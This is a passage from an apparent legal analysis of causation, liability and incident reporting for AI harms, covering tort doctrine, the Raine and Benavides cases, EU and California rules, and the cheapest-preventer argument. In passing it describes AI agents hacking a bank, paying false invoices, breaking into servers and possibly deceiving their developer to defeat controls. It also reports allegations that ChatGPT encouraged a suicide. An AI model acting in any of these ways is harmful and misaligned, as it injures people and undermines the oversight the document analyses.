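Carro and Lagnado studied only one type of crime and recruited online participants from only two countries. They also told participants things that an investigator would have to prove, such as that the AI had acted "autonomously" or that the user was "malicious". None of the stories involved a separate deployer, such as an employer that had put the AI into service and was supposed to supervise it. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable than those within them, because each experiment recruited its participants separately and their ages differed, averaging about 38 in the second experiment and 46 in the fourth.

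Ratings of cause or responsibility may also fail to predict what people do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered people more responsible for a selfish choice if they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's, but punished both groups equally. Similarly, a juror who thinks a user caused most of the harm might award the same damages against the developer as a juror who doesn't.

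For incident databases, the main risk is that labels will depend on what a journalist happened to mention. An annotator who reads that an AI chose to hack a bank will probably name the AI as the main cause. If the article adds that the developer did too little testing, the annotator may name the developer instead. Database editors can reduce this risk by giving annotators a fixed list of parties to consider, including any the article leaves out.

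## What each finding means for legal accountability

An investigator can report several causes of a harm, but a court has to decide who pays for it. In a negligence case, the injured party normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm, both in fact and closely enough to be held liable. Courts developed many of their causal rules for physical injuries and often leave purely financial losses to contract law, so this section uses the payment incident only to illustrate the reasoning.

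### Several sufficient causes

US courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. Its basic rule for factual causation is the but-for test. Section 27 adds an exception. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The classic example is two fires that merge and burn down a house when either alone would have destroyed it.

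The exception fits the employee's request and the agent's disposition in the original payment incident, so both count as causes, as they do under the NESS test. Neither the employee nor the developer can therefore avoid liability just by blaming the other. But the developer is liable only if it trained the agent carelessly or its product was defective, and section 27 does not address either question.

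The Restatement's commentary extends the idea to three people who carelessly lean on a parked car at the same moment and push it over a cliff. Each person is a cause, even though any two of them could have pushed the car over and none could have done so alone. The same reasoning would cover several users whose requests together overload a system, even if the system would have overloaded without one of the requests.

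Criminal statutes can set a stricter test for causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that when the drug sold would not have been enough to kill by itself, it must be a but-for cause of the death, not just a contributing one. The Court did not decide which test applies when the drug would have been enough by itself.

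A manipulative prompt that pushed an already defective agent further than necessary would be like the heroin in Burrage v. United States, which contributed to a death but was not shown to be a but-for cause of it. Because the Court in Burrage was interpreting the phrase "results from", the case may also affect how courts read AI statutes, several of which define incidents as harm "resulting from" something.

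California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The standard instructions normally add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges are supposed to omit that sentence when two independent causes were each sufficient to produce the harm, so the result is close to the one under section 27.

### Causes that something else cut off

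The words "at the same time" in section 27 exclude most preempted causes. If the employee's request at three o'clock cancels a payment the agent would have made at six, the agent's disposition would have caused a different, later loss. The developer is therefore not liable for the disposition, though it may still be liable for its filter. If the agent has already paid when the thief asks, the thief owes no damages for the request. A prosecutor could still charge the thief with attempted fraud, and a regulator can act against a dangerous product before it hurts anyone.

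A preempted cause can also reduce the damages that the actual culprit owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company had deprived him of only a brief period of life. The thief could similarly argue that the company whose money was stolen lost only three hours' use of it. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the developer escapes liability for the disposition and the company might then recover from neither.

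When a driver overrides an automated system, one possible cause of a crash can cut off another. This happened when a Tesla Model 3 hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. Any error Autopilot would otherwise have made therefore could not have caused the crash. A claim about the car's design could still survive, because Tesla chose what the accelerator overrides. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* also had a foot on the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

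### Later acts by people and machines

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, even though the earlier conduct is still a but-for cause. The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a powerful hacking agent without safeguards. If a customer uses it to hack a hospital, the developer can still be liable, because the risk of such crimes is part of what made the release careless. If the customer instead hits someone with the laptop running the agent, the developer is not liable for the injury.

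Product makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker that relies on misuse as a complete defence must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The jury may then treat the misuse as the "sole cause". This is a legal conclusion, since the harm may still not have happened without the product.

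A company's marketing can make misuse easier to foresee. For example, relying too much on a system called "Autopilot" would not be extraordinary behavior for a driver. In a case about a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023, a federal judge found the name misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled before trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report.

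Nobody can sue an AI agent, so if the agent's own decision superseded both the user's request and the developer's training as the cause of the harm, the victim would have no one to claim against. The risk standard usually avoids this. When a user asks for money and the agent hacks a bank, the developer can be liable if it carelessly failed to test for such behaviour, and the user can be liable if they should have expected it.

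### Oversight failures and the duty to act

A court asks whether an omission caused harm only after finding a duty to act. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from others unless they created the danger, undertook to guard against it or have a special relationship with someone involved. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who should recognise that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

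A plaintiff suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no such duty, it will not need to decide whether a warning would have prevented the shooting.

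In the payment incident, the company was the victim, but it also skipped the review. If it sued the developer, a court would probably reduce its damages for that failure. If the agent's payments had harmed a third party, that party could have sued the company for skipping the review.

It can be hard to prove that a working safeguard would have prevented harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some US courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery. If a properly built filter would have stopped only 40% of payments like this one, the company could not show that it would probably have kept its money. Under a lost-chance rule, it could claim 40% of its $40,000 loss, or $16,000. Courts have mostly limited that rule to medicine, so applying it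 to software would be a significant change.

When an alarm is broken and the operator would have ignored it anyway, correcting only one failure would not have prevented the harm. Neither failure passes the but-for test, so the case needs a different rule. Section 27 would make both failures causes if its word "acts" includes failures to act. Treating both as causes is also the fairest answer when a car's brakes are defective and the driver never used them.

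### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents.

OpenAI first argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. But earlier risk factors do not rule out a later cause. If Adam would have lived without the conversations, they were a but-for cause of his death, however vulnerable he already was. Tort law generally does not excuse defendants because a victim was unusually vulnerable.

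In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argues that any cause lay at least partly in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports two of the company's grounds, that Adam lacked parental consent and that he bypassed ChatGPT's protective measures.

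This idea of misuse is broader than the one in incident classification, which requires the user to intend harm. Using a chatbot without a parent's permission breaks the terms of service, but it doesn't show that the user intended harm. It is also a cause of the incident only if asking for permission would have changed what happened. Bypassing a safeguard is closer to the ordinary meaning of misuse.

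OpenAI benefits most if the jury finds that the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause, because it then pays nothing. If the misuse was foreseeable, California juries can still assign a percentage of fault to the person who died and reduce the damages accordingly. Either side could use the evidence about referrals to help, which suggests that OpenAI took care but also that it expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT.

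The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told NBC News that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market without full testing. Edelson also said that OpenAI twice changed its rules for the model so that ChatGPT had to engage in discussions of self-harm. If the model is still available, experts could re-run Adam's conversations under the earlier rules to see what ChatGPT would have written, but they could not determine what Adam would have done.

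The context of the conversations is also in dispute. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used selective portions of Adam's chats. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

No court has decided these questions yet. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused them all until a coordination judge took over. The Raines had opposed the grouping, which OpenAI supported. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, as of 1 December 2026, the families were still learning whether OpenAI could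 be held legally responsible.

An earlier chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, offers little guidance on causation. A federal court let claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed, but the parties settled before it ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such cases will depend on causation and the particular facts.

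The misuse defence applies differently in one of the cases grouped with *Raine*. First County Bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. She was not the user, so OpenAI cannot reduce the estate's claim by blaming her for how her son used ChatGPT. It would have to argue that his act was a superseding cause or that he should bear a share of the fault.

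### Percentages of fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A Tesla driver in Florida reached for a dropped phone and crashed, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said the driver alone was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

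The verdict is not final. The trial judge refused to set it aside in February 2026, but in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of the case.

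The percentages measure something different from a degree of responsibility. On Wright's analysis, the driver's inattention and the car's failure to stop were each but-for causes:

| | Driver's inattention | Car's failure to stop |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Jury's share of responsibility | 67% | 33% |
| Share of compensation | About $86 million | About $43 million |

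Under the Restatement, juries dividing fault should consider how each party created a risk, including what it knew and intended, and the strength of the causal connection. The driver's share of the fault might have been lower if a medical emergency had distracted him, but his degree of responsibility would still have been 1.

The shares must also add up to 100%. If the jury had assigned 10% to whoever designed the junction, it would have had to reduce someone else's share, even though the crash would have depended just as much on the driver and the car. So Tesla's 33% does not mean that its design caused a third of the crash.

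State law then determines how a party's percentage of fault affects what it must pay. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation. Under full joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, and Tesla would have had to try to recover the driver's share from him.

### Rules that change the burden of proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, without proof of carelessness. Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts must help them in several situations:

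- **The defendant withholds evidence.** If it fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **The damage is typical of the defect.** Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused damage of a kind typically consistent with it.
- **Proof is excessively difficult.** If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link too hard to prove, the court presumes it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

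The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer that has complete logs and can re-run its model can do this much more easily than one that has deleted its logs. The presumptions therefore partly address the concern that developers control the evidence that everyone else must use to build a causal model.

The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act or omission contributes to the damage alongside the defect. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in an AI product and injures someone, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, though it may have a claim against the criminal. But the injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. Arguing misuse would therefore help the developer much more in a case like *Raine*, where the user was the person harmed, than in one like First County Bank's, where the user harmed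 someone else.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the company that lost $40,000 could not. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A developer therefore cannot use a finding of misalignment to avoid liability, and a user who gave an agent a harmless goal cannot avoid it just by showing that the agent chose on its own to commit the crime.

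Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer may argue that the harm would have happened without its model, or that the user misused it. Developers therefore have a legal reason to emphasise what the user did and to call an incident misuse rather than misalignment.

### Which incidents a company must report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They usually have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or ten for a death. The EU has moved to postpone many of its rules on high-risk systems.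 Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

An indirect link that is only likely is enough to require reporting, so a provider cannot avoid it by calling an incident misuse or an oversight failure. A provider of a high-risk system must also inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the causes. OpenAI's rebuild in July, which erased the agents' messages, shows the risk of such changes, whether or not that rule would have applied to it.

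California's SB 53 makes the label matter more. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
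4. A model deceives its developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, to which the model would "materially contribute". It covers help with making weapons of mass destruction, so misuse on that scale is reportable. The developer may have nothing to report if a user's ordinary misuse kills one person, but a single injury is reportable if it results from the developer losing control of the model. The fourth kind of reportable incident requires no injury, but depends on what the model did to deceive its developer. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a finding that the agents deceived OpenAI would matter far more under this definition than the number of servers they entered.

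New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Its incident definition now closely follows California's. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and the developer had a reasonable way to prevent it. Courts apply much the same test to a superseding cause.

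The labels therefore have different consequences:

| Label | Legal consequences | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user may face damages or prosecution; the developer may still be liable if the misuse was foreseeable | The developer |
| Misalignment | The developer cannot plead autonomy in California, and deception or loss of control may trigger a report | The injured person, and a user who could not have foreseen the act |
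| Mistake | A defective product can still create liability, but there is no deliberate deception to report | The developer |
| Oversight failure | Whoever had the duty to check may be liable | The developer if the deployer had the duty; the deployer if the developer did |

### Should the best preventer pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should consider placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party may not be the one whose conduct seems to be the most important cause.

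Suppose the payment company would lose $40,000 a year to one false invoice. A reviewer costs $10,000 a year and stops 90% of such losses. The developer could spend $500,000 a year on an equally effective filter that protects 1,000 similar companies, or $500 per company. The filter would save each company $36,000 a year. A reviewer would then save only another $3,600, less than the $10,000 cost. On these numbers, the developer should improve the filter and the company should not hire a reviewer, even though both failures were but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1.

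The argument for making the developer pay is strongest when causes are hard to separate. The developer can test the model, correct a fault for every customer and spread the cost through its prices. Basing liability on the ability to prevent harm also avoids disputes over a few milliseconds of network delay. Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to prove individual causation for similar reasons. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify its maker. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove it had not made the drug their mothers took.

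One objection is fairness. People reasonably expect a thief to answer for a theft before a developer that could have cheaply prevented it. Liability based on prevention alone could also make developers pay for any harm people do with a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people, which the developer does not capture in its revenue. The cheapest preventer can also be hard to identify. In the example above, it would be the reviewer if the improved filter protected only ten companies.

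Most versions of the proposal still require a causal finding, because to know that a better filter would have prevented a loss, an investigator has to work out what would have happened with one. The sensible arrangement is to require that a party causally contributed to the loss before it has to pay, then use the cost of prevention to decide what care each party owed. Courts already do something similar in negligence cases when they compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it would have reduced.

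Ramakrishnan proposes changes to make negligence law work better for AI. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or intentional tort, the injured party could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Developers would also owe a duty of care for some financial and emotional injuries caused by such behaviour. A developer might then face a claim if its agent knowingly paid a false invoice, even though the loss was only financial. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which US law does not generally require proof of carelessness.

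Neither approach removes developers' incentive to avoid learning about risks. A developer that investigates its model's dispositions may produce the evidence that later makes it liable, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage investigation and disclosure. Assigning developers more liability because they are best placed to prevent harm could make this worse. Ramakrishnan therefore argues for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or credible independent experts given the power to check that developers are investigating these risks properly.
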